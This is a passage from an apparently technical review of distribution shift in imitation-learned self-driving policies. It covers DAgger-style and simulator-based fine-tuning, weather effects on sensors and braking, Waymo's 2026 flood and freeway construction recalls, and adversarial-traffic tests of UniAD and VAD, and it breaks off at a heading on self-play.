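Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo used this method in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). Their policy took a top-down drawing of the road and nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so showing the car in a shifted position only required redrawing the scene. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the team added penalties for plans that did either. They also hid the car's past positions in a random share of the training examples to discourage the network from just extending the car's past motion.

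The developer has to guess which mistakes the policy will make. Random sideways shifts, for example, may not resemble the slow drift in heading that ruins a turn at a junction.

### Letting the policy drive

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, removes the guesswork because the policy itself finds the positions. The method of Ross and colleagues works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the recorded drives.
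2. Let the policy drive, and store the situations it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that drives best.

Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o(s)),\,y^*(s)\big)\big]$$

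where $o(s)$ is what the policy observes in situation $s$, $y^*(s)$ is the expert's answer, and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of situations that the policy reaches with weights $\theta$. Cloning minimises the same kind of loss over the situations that the recorded driver reached. Here, changing the weights also changes the situations, which is why DAgger needs several rounds.

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

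$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+c$$

As before, $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ decisions, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $c$ is a constant. The extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive, whereas in the worst case for cloning it grows with the square of the length. Each new version trains on the situations that earlier versions got into, so it can keep failing only by reaching new kinds of situation, and eventually few of those remain.

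"Enough" rounds means on the order of $uT$, or about 12,000 for a minute of driving with $T=600$ and $u=20$. The driving studies below use between one and about a hundred. The guarantee is also weak if the policy's own sensors don't provide enough information to predict the expert's answer, because $\epsilon_N$ is then large.

It is hard for a person to act as the expert for driving. Step 2 would put a policy that still makes mistakes into real traffic, and anyone labelling the recordings afterwards would have to steer without seeing the car respond. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, call repeated expert labelling impractical for driving. Current methods mostly let the policy drive in a simulator. They replace the person with the recorded drive, a program that knows the exact position of everything in the scene, or a reward.

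### The recorded drive as teacher

In RoaD, the policy drives through AlpaSim's reconstruction of a recorded scene. At each step it proposes 64 paths, and the car follows the one closest to where the human drove over the next two seconds. If that path is on average more than three metres from the human's, the software bends it back to the human's over three seconds. The policy then trains on these drives as if they were human ones.

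A policy can learn from its own output because selecting among its proposals adds information. The car drifts roughly as it would in use, and training then favours whichever of the policy's proposals brought it closest to the human's path.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues started with a policy similar to Alpamayo-R1, already trained on 20,000 hours of human driving. They ran it three times through each of 8,251 scenes, about 138 hours in total, and then trained it once on the results. On 920 other scenes, the average distance between incidents (collisions the policy caused or departures from the marked road) rose from 444 to 630 metres. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 5.3% to 2.4%.

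Some of the improvement came from adapting the policy to simulated images, since training on the human drives re-rendered in AlpaSim raised the distance to 499 metres. Without guidance towards the human's path, RoaD reached only 485 metres. A second round raised the distance to 661 metres, but the collision rate rose back to 4.2%.

A recorded drive is a good training target only while the policy stays close to the recorded path and timing. If the human driver passed a parked van while the oncoming lane was clear, taking the same path three seconds later may be dangerous.

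### A program as teacher

A program can compute what the policy should do from the position it has actually reached, but even a program that drives well may choose poor actions from there. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that CARLA researchers often use as the expert. They let SimLingo, a camera-based policy, drive until it crashed, then checked what PDM-Lite would have done in the moments before. About 30% of PDM-Lite's actions would still have ended in a collision. PDM-Lite mainly brakes along its planned route, and sometimes there was no longer room to stop.

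Zhong and colleagues changed the teacher in three ways:

- It also considers paths shifted sideways and, inside junctions, slowing down instead of stopping. A short simulation checks each option for collisions.
- In some of the drives, it takes over close to the last moment at which one of those options still works. The policy therefore gets into realistic trouble first.
- It ignores vehicles outside the policy's field of view, because the policy can't learn to react to something it can't see.

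Researchers collected about 51,000 examples on CARLA's public training routes and retrained SimLingo on three new examples for every old one. Longest6 v2 has routes about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's. Fail2Drive pairs familiar scenes with altered versions that contain unseen objects and layouts.

| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 85.1 | 90.3 |
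| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2 | Driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Longest6 v2 | Route completed | 70% | 88% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Driving score | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, altered | Driving score | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Fail2Drive, altered | Success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The last row suggests that practice on the policy's own near misses can also help with some external shift. In one type of altered scene, a vehicle blocks the whole road. SimLingo often drove into it, but the retrained policy slowed and stopped, even though the training routes contained no such scene. However, Fail2Drive uses the same simulator as the training, and the retrained policy still failed a third of the altered scenes.

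The new teacher drives worse than PDM-Lite, scoring 93 on Bench2Drive against 97, but the policy it taught scored 90, against 88 for the policy PDM-Lite taught. The timing of takeovers also differed, so the choice of teacher may not explain the whole improvement. *LEAD* (2025) reached 95 on the same benchmark with a different network and a large dataset from an expert matched more closely to what the policy can perceive. Better demonstrations may therefore provide some of DAgger's benefit on this benchmark.

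In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler teacher in AlpaSim. They retrained 5% of openpilot, as the LaWanle researchers did for their turning policy. The teacher shifts the centreline of the route by up to half a metre to match the human's position in the lane, then computes a smooth path back to the shifted line over two to three seconds. If the car is more than five metres or 60 degrees off, the teacher computes no path.

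The policy drove once through 1,031 scenes and four times through another 719. This produced 273,000 examples with a recovery path and 41,000 without one. For the 41,000, training only penalised plans that came too close to road edges or other road users, or strayed into the wrong lanes. At five seconds per example, a person would have taken about 380 hours to label the other 273,000.

| Test | openpilot | Lao Siji | Connection with training |
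|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim, 433 scenes | 0.377 | 0.907 | Separate scenes, but the team used them to choose the design |
| HUGSIM | 0.182 | 0.460 | Not used for training or design |
| Odyssey | 11.2 | 49.4 | 68 of 100 routes share logs with the training data |
| NAVSIM, second version | 80.5 | 88.7 | Training included NAVSIM's own training split |

The original openpilot was bound to score poorly because it could not take a route as input. Training on human logs alone raised the AlpaSim score to 0.766, and five rounds of training on the policy's own driving added another 0.14, mostly in the first two rounds. These scores were measured with a hand-written layer that sets the car's speed. Without that layer, when the plan went straight to the simulator's controller, the five rounds added 0.32.

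When Gao and colleagues removed 70,000 altered recordings from the final training, the score fell by 0.063, even though all the examples from the policy's own drives remained. They suggest the altered recordings helped because they cover states near every recorded moment, while the drives cover only states that earlier versions of the policy happened to reach.

The recipe did not teach braking, since the teacher's training signal never included slowing down. Front collisions stayed at about 15 of the 433 scenes. Openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead, combined with a rule that limits speed, prevented many others. Without that limit, front collisions rose to 76.

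### Learning from rewards while driving

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy drives, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike offline reinforcement learning, this method lets the policy try actions whose value it has overestimated and correct those estimates.

The reward can be as simple as staying near the human. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, score the car's position at each step by

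$$r=e^{-\alpha\,\delta/\kappa}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the car and the human's position at that moment, $\kappa$ is how far the human moved in that step, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the score is. (The full reward also compares speeds.) If $\alpha$ is 1 and the human moves one metre per step, a car half a metre away earns 0.61. Cloning scores each action separately, but here an action that takes the car off its line also lowers later rewards until the policy corrects it.

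The same small network scored 32.4 in nuPlan's reactive traffic after cloning and 86.5 after training with this reward. The cloned version is a weak baseline, since more elaborate cloned planners score between 77 and 83. DriveMLP also receives exact positions instead of images, so this training takes little compute.

Simulating drives takes much more computation for camera policies. Da Col and colleagues needed 524 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs to run a policy through 32 scenes of 20 seconds each. In a separate experiment without images, reinforcement learning took 6.2 million nine-second drives to come within 5% of a strong policy's score. That many drives would take almost a year and a half at the speed of the camera simulation.

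OPTED therefore uses reinforcement learning only to train a teacher, in a simulator without images. The camera policy then drives by itself, and the teacher provides the training targets for those drives, as in DAgger. In the image-free experiment, this method reached the same level after 6,800 drives. On 441 unseen AlpaSim scenes, one camera model's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 out of 100, and another's rose from 3.9 to 37.1.

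However, the share of scenes in which the first model had an at-fault collision rose from 10% to 23%. Da Col and colleagues calculate that the distance between collisions hardly changed, because the model also drove further before failing. Its higher score came mostly from staying on the road.

Other methods reduce the number of full drives. *CRAFT* (2026) scores alternative plans from the same moment. It uses closed-loop drives to correct these scores, which take little compute to produce but leave out how traffic would respond. *PerlAD* (2026) keeps the recorded sensor data and predicts other road users' reactions. Its policy improved as more of the training used predicted reactions instead of replay.

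### Correcting the plan in use

A developer can also leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its output. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two additions to an existing policy. One proposes several improved plans, and the other estimates the long-term value of each so that the car can follow the best. They create the training data by rotating, warping and adding noise to the policy's planned actions and simulating the resulting drives. They report better driving in reconstructed nuScenes scenes, including hazardous ones. But here too, choosing the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans whose values are overestimated.

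*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) adapts planners at test time without retraining them. A separate network converts the image features of an unfamiliar simulator into ones that suit the planner. A new scoring rule ranks the planner's candidate paths, counting only the seconds each path covers. The car keeps its previous plan unless a new one scores higher. This is a little like action chunking, except that the car keeps checking the old plan against new observations.

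In reactive traffic, the method raised the driving scores of three planners from 60 to 79, 45 to 63 and 32 to 54. It can only choose among the paths the planner produces, so it can't help if none of them leads back to the lane.

### Simulator errors and real cars

A policy trained in a simulator may learn to rely on the simulator's faults. For instance, reconstructed images get blurrier as the car leaves the recorded path, so a network could learn to use the blur to judge its distance from that path. RoaD, OPTED and Lao Siji all freeze the image-processing layers, which limits this kind of learning.

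Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested how much of RoaD's improvement depended on the kind of image used in training. They reconstructed 75 scenes with the training technique, which builds a scene from small coloured blobs, and again with an older technique, which stores the scene in a neural network. RoaD raised the driving score from 0.28 to 0.75 with the training technique and from 0.33 to 0.58 with the older one. The gain was about half as large with the older technique, though the first figure varied widely between runs.

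Simulated views are unreliable far from the recorded path, so RoaD's evaluation excludes incidents more than four metres from it, and the AlpaSim tests of OPTED and Lao Siji fail a car that strays that far. None of these tests shows whether a policy can recover from a larger deviation.

Replayed traffic can also discourage caution. Gao and colleagues tried making their policy, Lao Siji, stop where the human had stopped and for as long, but found no measurable benefit. If the car then set off slightly late, the replayed car behind ran into it. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which they knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They suspect that rules meant to stop the car from lagging contributed to this.

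A learned world model can predict compressed features instead of rendering images. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Latent Space Generative World Models* (2024) describes an NVIDIA policy trained with such a model on 450 hours of real driving. The policy recovered from an artificial control delay of about 250 milliseconds, but the test ran in another simulator.

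RoaD, RoG-DAgger, Lao Siji and OPTED have results only from simulation. The best evidence of transfer to real cars comes from comma.ai, the company that develops openpilot. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), it trained policies on their own simulated driving. The simulator generated images either by shifting the viewpoint of recorded ones or by using a world model. The company then used these policies for driver assistance on real roads, where they controlled only the steering.

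## Changes in weather, light and road surface

Rain, snow, fog and darkness are external shifts that can change what the sensors pick up and how the car responds when it brakes or steers. Snow affects both. Fog mostly affects the sensors, and a car in fog can still brake well. Black ice can look like an ordinary wet road, so it mostly affects the car's motion.

### What the sensors lose

Fog scatters light, so distant objects fade into grey in a camera image. A raindrop on the windscreen bends the light and smears part of the view. Low sun can wash out everything near it in the image. Glare and fog were both involved in crashes of Tesla cars using the company's driver-assistance software. At night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects.

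Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on only clear daytime images, 12,424 in total, and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors are networks that draw boxes around cars, buses, trucks and people. Their accuracy fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. A drop of that size would take a detector's score from 0.60 in clear daylight to 0.22. The clear images and the others came from different datasets, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of the drop. Accuracy fell most for buses, but the fog images contain only 23 of them.

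Lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark. Its pulses have to travel to an object and back, though, and droplets or snowflakes scatter some of them on the way. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, model this loss with a formula for the probability that a return from distance $d$ survives:

$$P(d)=e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how severe the weather is. When $\alpha$ is 0.02 per metre, 37% of returns from 50 metres survive, and 14% of those from 100 metres do.

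This loss adds to the normal drop in the number of laser points with distance. Suppose a pedestrian 50 metres away reflects 20 laser points in clear air. At 100 metres, the beams have spread apart and only about five hit the pedestrian. In the fog of this example, the expected numbers are seven points at 50 metres and 0.7 at 100 metres, and about half of all scans would contain no point from the pedestrian at the longer distance. Particles close to the sensor also reflect light, which produces points where there is no object.

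The formula is a simplification because it removes each point independently, whereas real fog drifts in banks and can hide a whole object at once. Radar penetrates fog and rain much better than lidar but gives a coarser picture of the scene.

### What the road does to the car

Tyres can slow a car by at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest distance in which a car can stop from speed $v$ is then

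$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

A car braking from 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) takes about 23 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, and 82 metres with 0.2, typical of packed snow. Each tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 1.8 metres.

A policy that copies driving from dry roads can be dangerous on snow. Suppose the recorded drivers approached stopped cars at 40 mph and started to brake 40 metres away. On a dry road, they had more grip than they needed. On packed snow, a policy that approaches at the same speed and starts braking at the same point, as hard as the tyres allow, hits the stopped car at nearly 29 mph. It would have to approach at 28 mph or less to stop in time. The policy would still get a perfect score in an open-loop test on dry recordings.

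Bends have a similar limit, because a car needs a friction coefficient of at least $v^2/(gR)$ to follow a bend of radius $R$. Taking a 50-metre bend at 10 metres per second, which is gentle on a dry road, needs 0.204. On the packed snow of this example, the car would slide slightly wide even if the policy chose exactly the right curvature, so the external shift would lead to policy-induced shift as well.

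Recordings from snowy places help, since most people slow down on a snow-covered road and a policy can learn to do the same. But a camera can't measure friction, and the car may not detect ice until its wheels slip. A developer can instead cap the speed whenever the temperature or forecast suggests poor grip, though the car will then drive slowly on many roads that aren't slippery.

In falling snow, the car needs more distance to brake, and its lidar loses more returns over that longer distance. At 40 mph, the car has to notice an obstacle 82 metres away instead of 23. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, about 63% of lidar returns survive from 23 metres and about a fifth from 82 metres.

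### The same disturbances in a recording and on a street

Lambertenghi and colleagues wanted to know whether tests on artificially disturbed recordings predict what happens on a road. They assembled 72 disturbances, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar scans, including snow, glare, sensor noise, blur, odd colours and missing laser beams. Each disturbance has several levels of severity.

They applied them to two systems that drove a Volkswagen Passat. One is a small network, trained to imitate 150 drives, that turns camera images into steering. The other groups lidar points into objects by their geometry and uses a map to plan a path around them. The second system doesn't learn its driving from recordings, so its results show what bad lidar data can do to a planner but aren't direct evidence about learned policies.

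The tests had three levels:

1. The researchers disturbed a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its output on the clean version.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computer, to see whether the disturbance software could keep up with the sensors.
3. They disturbed the live sensor data while the system drove the car at 20 km/h along a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

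The second level could not include some of the most relevant weather. The software that adds fog or falling rain to camera images was too slow, so the camera system was never tested with either on the street. The most detailed lidar snow model was also too slow, at about 36 seconds per scan, so the team wrote faster lidar approximations of snow, rain and fog, including the exponential loss described above.

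Results on the recording predicted failures on the street poorly. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. None of the five worst camera disturbances on the recording were among the five worst on the street. This last comparison is limited because there were only 119 street runs, about one for each combination of disturbance and severity. Many combinations tie for the highest failure rate, so the choice of the top five is partly arbitrary.

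Larger measured losses in steering accuracy or detection did not always lead to worse driving. A filter that keeps edges but removes broad areas of light and dark caused an average squared steering error of only 0.10 on the recording, but at full strength on the street, the car hit something after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops caused an error eight times as large, yet the car finished the route even with the raindrops at full strength. With lidar, randomly thinning the points reduced detections by 26% and caused no failure, while simulated rain reduced them by only 9% and the car failed at every severity.

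Timing probably explains much of this. During the lidar runs, the system repeatedly failed to detect parked vehicles for brief periods, which kept disrupting the planned path. These brief gaps barely change an average over a recording. Squared error also doesn't show whether the steering errors all pushed the car in the same direction and so added up.

### Training on disturbed images

The same researchers then retrained the camera network, adding one randomly disturbed copy of each training image, which doubled the data. They tested the old and new versions in real conditions on the full 450-metre street, with three runs per version in each condition.

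| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Retrained network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a large improvement, and on a real car. It also suggests that disturbances need not look realistic to be useful in training. For testing, realism seems to matter more. The original network had coped with simulated raindrops at full strength, but real ones ended all three of its runs between 35% and 61% of the way along. (The simulated test used a shorter part of the street, so the comparison is not exact.)

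The evidence is still thin, because fifteen runs of 450 metres cover less than seven kilometres, and zero failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in five. Both versions trained on the same street where they were tested. No control version trained for longer on clean images alone, and the retrained network also drove more smoothly in ordinary conditions, so some of the gain may have little to do with weather.

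The experiment also didn't test grip. The network controlled only the steering, and at 20 km/h a car can stop in about eight metres even with a friction coefficient of 0.2. On the wet road, both versions drove the same street at the same speed and only the original failed, so the look of the wet surface probably caused the failure. Retraining on altered images can't teach a policy that braking takes longer on snow, because the recorded speeds and braking points stay the same.

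### A flooded road in San Antonio

Neither a camera nor a lidar can reliably measure the depth of water on a road. Recordings contain many examples of drivers slowing down for shallow puddles and continuing, but few of drivers entering deep water. Developers can't flood streets to collect the missing examples, but they can generate them with a world model.

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. Government Technology reported that the water then pulled the car into an active waterway, and that high water had caught another Waymo car in the city about two weeks earlier.

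Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles. It said that on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing the maps and adding weather-related limits on when and where the cars operate. In the filing, Waymo doesn't mention any change to what a car does once it meets deep water.

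Such limits work only if the company knows in time where the water will be. In May, a month after the interim remedy, an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck in a downpour in Atlanta, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Streets there flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert, The Next Web reported. Waymo paused its Atlanta service and was still working on software to detect flooded roads, according to Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reported pauses in six cities by late May.

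In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing it. It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed that report. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, for a later recall over freeway construction zones, does describe new software.

### The Bay Area suspension of November 18

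In November, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. During a storm on the morning of the 18th, one stopped at Oak and Cole streets in San Francisco, where water was spouting from manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes, which a bystander who filmed it said was the shallowest. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets.

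The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, puts the suspension at about 11 a.m. Waymo told reporters that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The cars still on the road had to deal with the water. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company suspended the service again five days later, this time before the next storm arrived.

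Stopping in front of shallow water is much less dangerous than driving into deep water, but it can trap other drivers on a flooding street. The November events suggest that Waymo's cars still could not reliably tell passable water from impassable water, or could not act on the difference. They don't show that the recall remedy failed, because the recall concerned cars that did not stop on faster roads.

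### Whether learned behaviour was at fault

A learned habit could have caused the San Antonio incident. If most recorded drivers slow down for standing water and continue, a cloned policy would do the same. Few recorded drivers stop in the lane of a 40 mph road, which would fit the limits of the defect Waymo described.

Other causes fit equally well. The system may have underestimated the depth, or engineers may have written a rule against stopping on fast roads, where a car behind could hit the taxi. Waymo's validation layer evidently approved the car's path, either because it has no test for deep water or because it relied on the same wrong depth estimate. The Next Web wrote that the system lacked a condition that would force a stop at water, but that claim isn't in Waymo's filing, where the field for the cause is blank.

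The filing rules out the possibility that the car failed to notice the water at all. The interim remedy does not narrow down the cause further, since keeping cars away from floods would help whatever the fault was. The final remedy could narrow it down, because new training data would suggest a learned habit, while a new stopping rule would suggest a gap in the hand-written checks.

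## Changes in place, road layout and the behaviour of other road users

Even on a dry road in clear daylight, driving conditions can differ from those in the recorded traffic. The car may be in a new city, its cameras may be mounted at a different height, a road crew may have closed a lane, or other drivers may react in ways that no recorded driver faced.

### Moving a policy to another city and another car

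Traffic rules vary from place to place. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they generally may not. A policy cloned from recordings made elsewhere would therefore tend to break the law there. Differences between cars also matter, because a developer who downloads a published model rarely has the same cameras as the cars that recorded its training data.

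In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted published models to new vehicles at Toyota's North American research division. They recorded one 51-minute human drive of 13.2 km through a downtown area and scored 14 planners on part of it, using an extended NAVSIM score that also covers stop signs, crosswalks and people directing traffic. The planners scored between 0.65 and 0.78, compared with 0.91 for the human driver and 0.88 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. The planners' most frequent failure was planning to drive into the stopped car ahead when a queue began to move.

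The new cameras caused one group of faults. A published object detector scored only 0.041 out of 1 for finding vehicles on a five-camera car, even though it had the correct calibration. The researchers made three corrections without retraining it:

- **Field of view.** They re-rendered the images to look as if the original cameras had taken them, which raised the score to 0.200.
- **Camera height.** The new cameras sat 20 to 30 cm higher. From 1.75 metres up, a point on the road 20 metres away appears as far below the horizon as a point 17 metres away does from 1.5 metres, so a detector that judges distance this way places objects too close. Adjusting for height raised the score to 0.207.
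- **Timing.** The detector had learned from two images a second, and the new car supplied ten. Updating its memory only every half second raised the score to 0.420.

Timing also affected a second detector, which estimates speed by dividing an object's apparent movement by the time between images. A 5 cm error in movement causes a speed error of 0.1 metres per second when images are half a second apart, but 0.5 metres per second when they are a tenth of a second apart. At ten images a second, this detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second.

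Better detection improved driving in simulation. When PDM-Closed used the first detector, the corrections raised its success rate on 16-second drives from 71% to 80%. With perfect information about the objects in view, its success rate was 90%.

### A planner that keeps speeding up

Zhu and colleagues also retrained one of the planners on the local drive. At first it learned to infer the human driver's decision to brake from the car's current acceleration, much like the network that relied on the brake light. They corrected this by hiding the acceleration in half the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest.

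They then tried rewarding plans that scored well over their full length. This raised the open-loop score but made the closed-loop driving worse, because the planner tended to begin each plan about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. Such an error barely affects the score, which changed by less than 0.001 when the researchers made the start of the human's own path 1 metre per second faster. But the car carries out only the first half second of each plan, so it repeats the speed-up every time it replans. If nothing slowed it down, it would gain almost 5 metres per second in four seconds.

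The remedy was to simulate this repeated replanning during training. The planner receives the original recorded images and the speed and position that its own earlier plans would have produced. The reward also favours initial speed changes within human drivers' range. Each simulated run takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when a world model generates new images.

| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collision | Stall |
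|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Cloning on the local drive | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Cloning, then reward for whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Cloning, then replanning with generated images | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Cloning, then replanning with recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The success rates come from 90 four-second events, or six minutes of driving, inside a world model with replayed traffic. The last two rows differ by only about two events. The planner did not drive a real car in any of these tests, and the test streets, though separate from the training streets, came from the same drive. The harm from rewarding whole plans may be specific to this dataset. In a repeat of the experiment on NAVSIM, that reward raised the success rate slightly, from 88.3% after cloning to 89.6%.

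The detector scores, by contrast, come from recordings by three real sets of cameras. A version of the timing correction now runs in the driving software on one of the team's vehicles.

### Waymo's freeway construction recall

A road can also change while the city and the car stay the same. When a crew closes a freeway lane, cones and temporary signs override the lane markings and the map.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway travel, because they could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

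On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries.

Waymo said that the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults need different remedies. More recordings of cones could improve recognition, but a car that recognises the cones may still drive between them if its software gives another hazard higher priority.

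Waymo's first filing with NHTSA described the remedy only in general terms. The July version lists several changes:

- The software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned construction zones better in advance, and its remote staff can give more help to a car that enters one.

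Waymo updated the cars between June 16 and June 29 and began returning them to freeways on June 25. It gave no figures for how often the updated cars still enter construction zones.

The improvements that followed the April events did not prevent those in May, when the cars entered by a different route. The seven entries in one day also suggest a risk in running one policy across a fleet. A layout that leads one car into a mistake will probably do the same to the next, so several cars can repeat it before the company reacts. As in the flood recall, the field for the cause is blank, so it is unclear how far learned behaviour was responsible.

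### Reactions that the log does not contain

A log shows how people reacted to the recorded driver. A policy that drives differently will get different reactions, even on the same road and among the same people.

Suppose a car joins a motorway at 20 metres per second, gaining 1 metre per second every second, and the car behind it in the lane is travelling at 25 metres per second. The driver behind may slow by 1 metre per second every second or hold their speed.

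| Gap when the car pulls in | Driver behind eases off | Driver behind holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | Gap shrinks to 34 metres | Gap shrinks to 27.5 metres |
| 10 metres | Gap shrinks to 4 metres | Collision after 2.8 seconds |

If the recorded drivers always waited for a 40-metre gap before merging, the log contains only safe merges, because a gap that size leaves plenty of room however the other driver reacts. When a policy pulls into a 10-metre gap, the other driver's reaction determines whether there is a crash, and the log has no examples of how drivers react to such merges.

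A log with some 10-metre merges can be even more misleading, because of the problem that Selim and colleagues tried to correct: people mostly pull into such a small gap when the driver behind is already slowing. Suppose the driver behind eased off in 95 of 100 recorded merges of this kind, but only 60% of all drivers would do so for a car that pulled in without waiting for a sign. Then

$$P(\text{eases off}\mid\text{recorded driver merged})=0.95,\qquad P(\text{eases off}\mid do(\text{merge}))=0.60$$

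where $do(\text{merge})$ means that the car merges whatever the driver behind is doing. A policy that took every 10-metre gap would need someone to brake hard or swerve in 40% of its merges, eight times as often as the log suggests. More recordings of the same drivers would measure the 95% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 60%.

Extra caution also changes the traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared cautious, normal and aggressive settings of one policy in simulated traffic. The policy collided most often on the aggressive setting, but it collided slightly more often on the cautious setting than on the normal one. They think the cautious policy's hesitation in dense traffic caused unsafe situations.

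### UniAD and VAD among adversarial vehicles

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how UniAD and VAD perform when other drivers cut in or brake suddenly. They used generated camera images and 500 traffic segments from Waymo's logs.

Each segment ran twice. In the first run, the policy drove through replayed traffic, and the software stored its path. A prediction model then proposed 32 paths for a nearby vehicle, and the software scored each one by

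$$p\,c^{\,w_c}\,e^{-w_jJ},\qquad c=\gamma^{\,t_c-1}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the prediction model gives the path, $t_c$ is the time step at which the path would first hit the tested car, and $J$ measures how jerky the path is. The constants $w_c$ and $w_j$ weight collisions and smoothness, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives earlier collisions more weight. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $w_c=1$, a collision at the first step counts almost three times as much as one at the eleventh. In the second run, the nearby vehicle followed the path with the highest score.

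| Policy | Traffic | Driving score | Segments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Replayed | 0.683 | 86.7% |
| UniAD | Adversarial | 0.356 | 39.8% |
| VAD | Replayed | 0.615 | 80.6% |
| VAD | Adversarial | 0.340 | 40.8% |

Both policies stayed on the road about as often as before, so most of the drop came from collisions. VAD's comfort score was nearly perfect in both kinds of traffic, which suggests it almost never braked or swerved hard to avoid a crash.

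The results don't show how often these policies would crash in ordinary traffic, because the software searched for dangerous paths. Geng and colleagues did not test how a careful human driver would have done in the same situations, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. The other vehicle kept to its path even where a real driver would have braked to avoid a collision.

The policies may also have failed to detect some of the adversarial vehicles. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the adversarial driving rather than the images, but UniAD's detection score was 18.5 on their generated images and 37.9 on real ones. The tests with and without adversarial driving both used generated images, so poor detection can't explain the whole drop in performance. Poor detection may still have mattered more when a vehicle was about to hit the car.

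### Learning interaction through self-play

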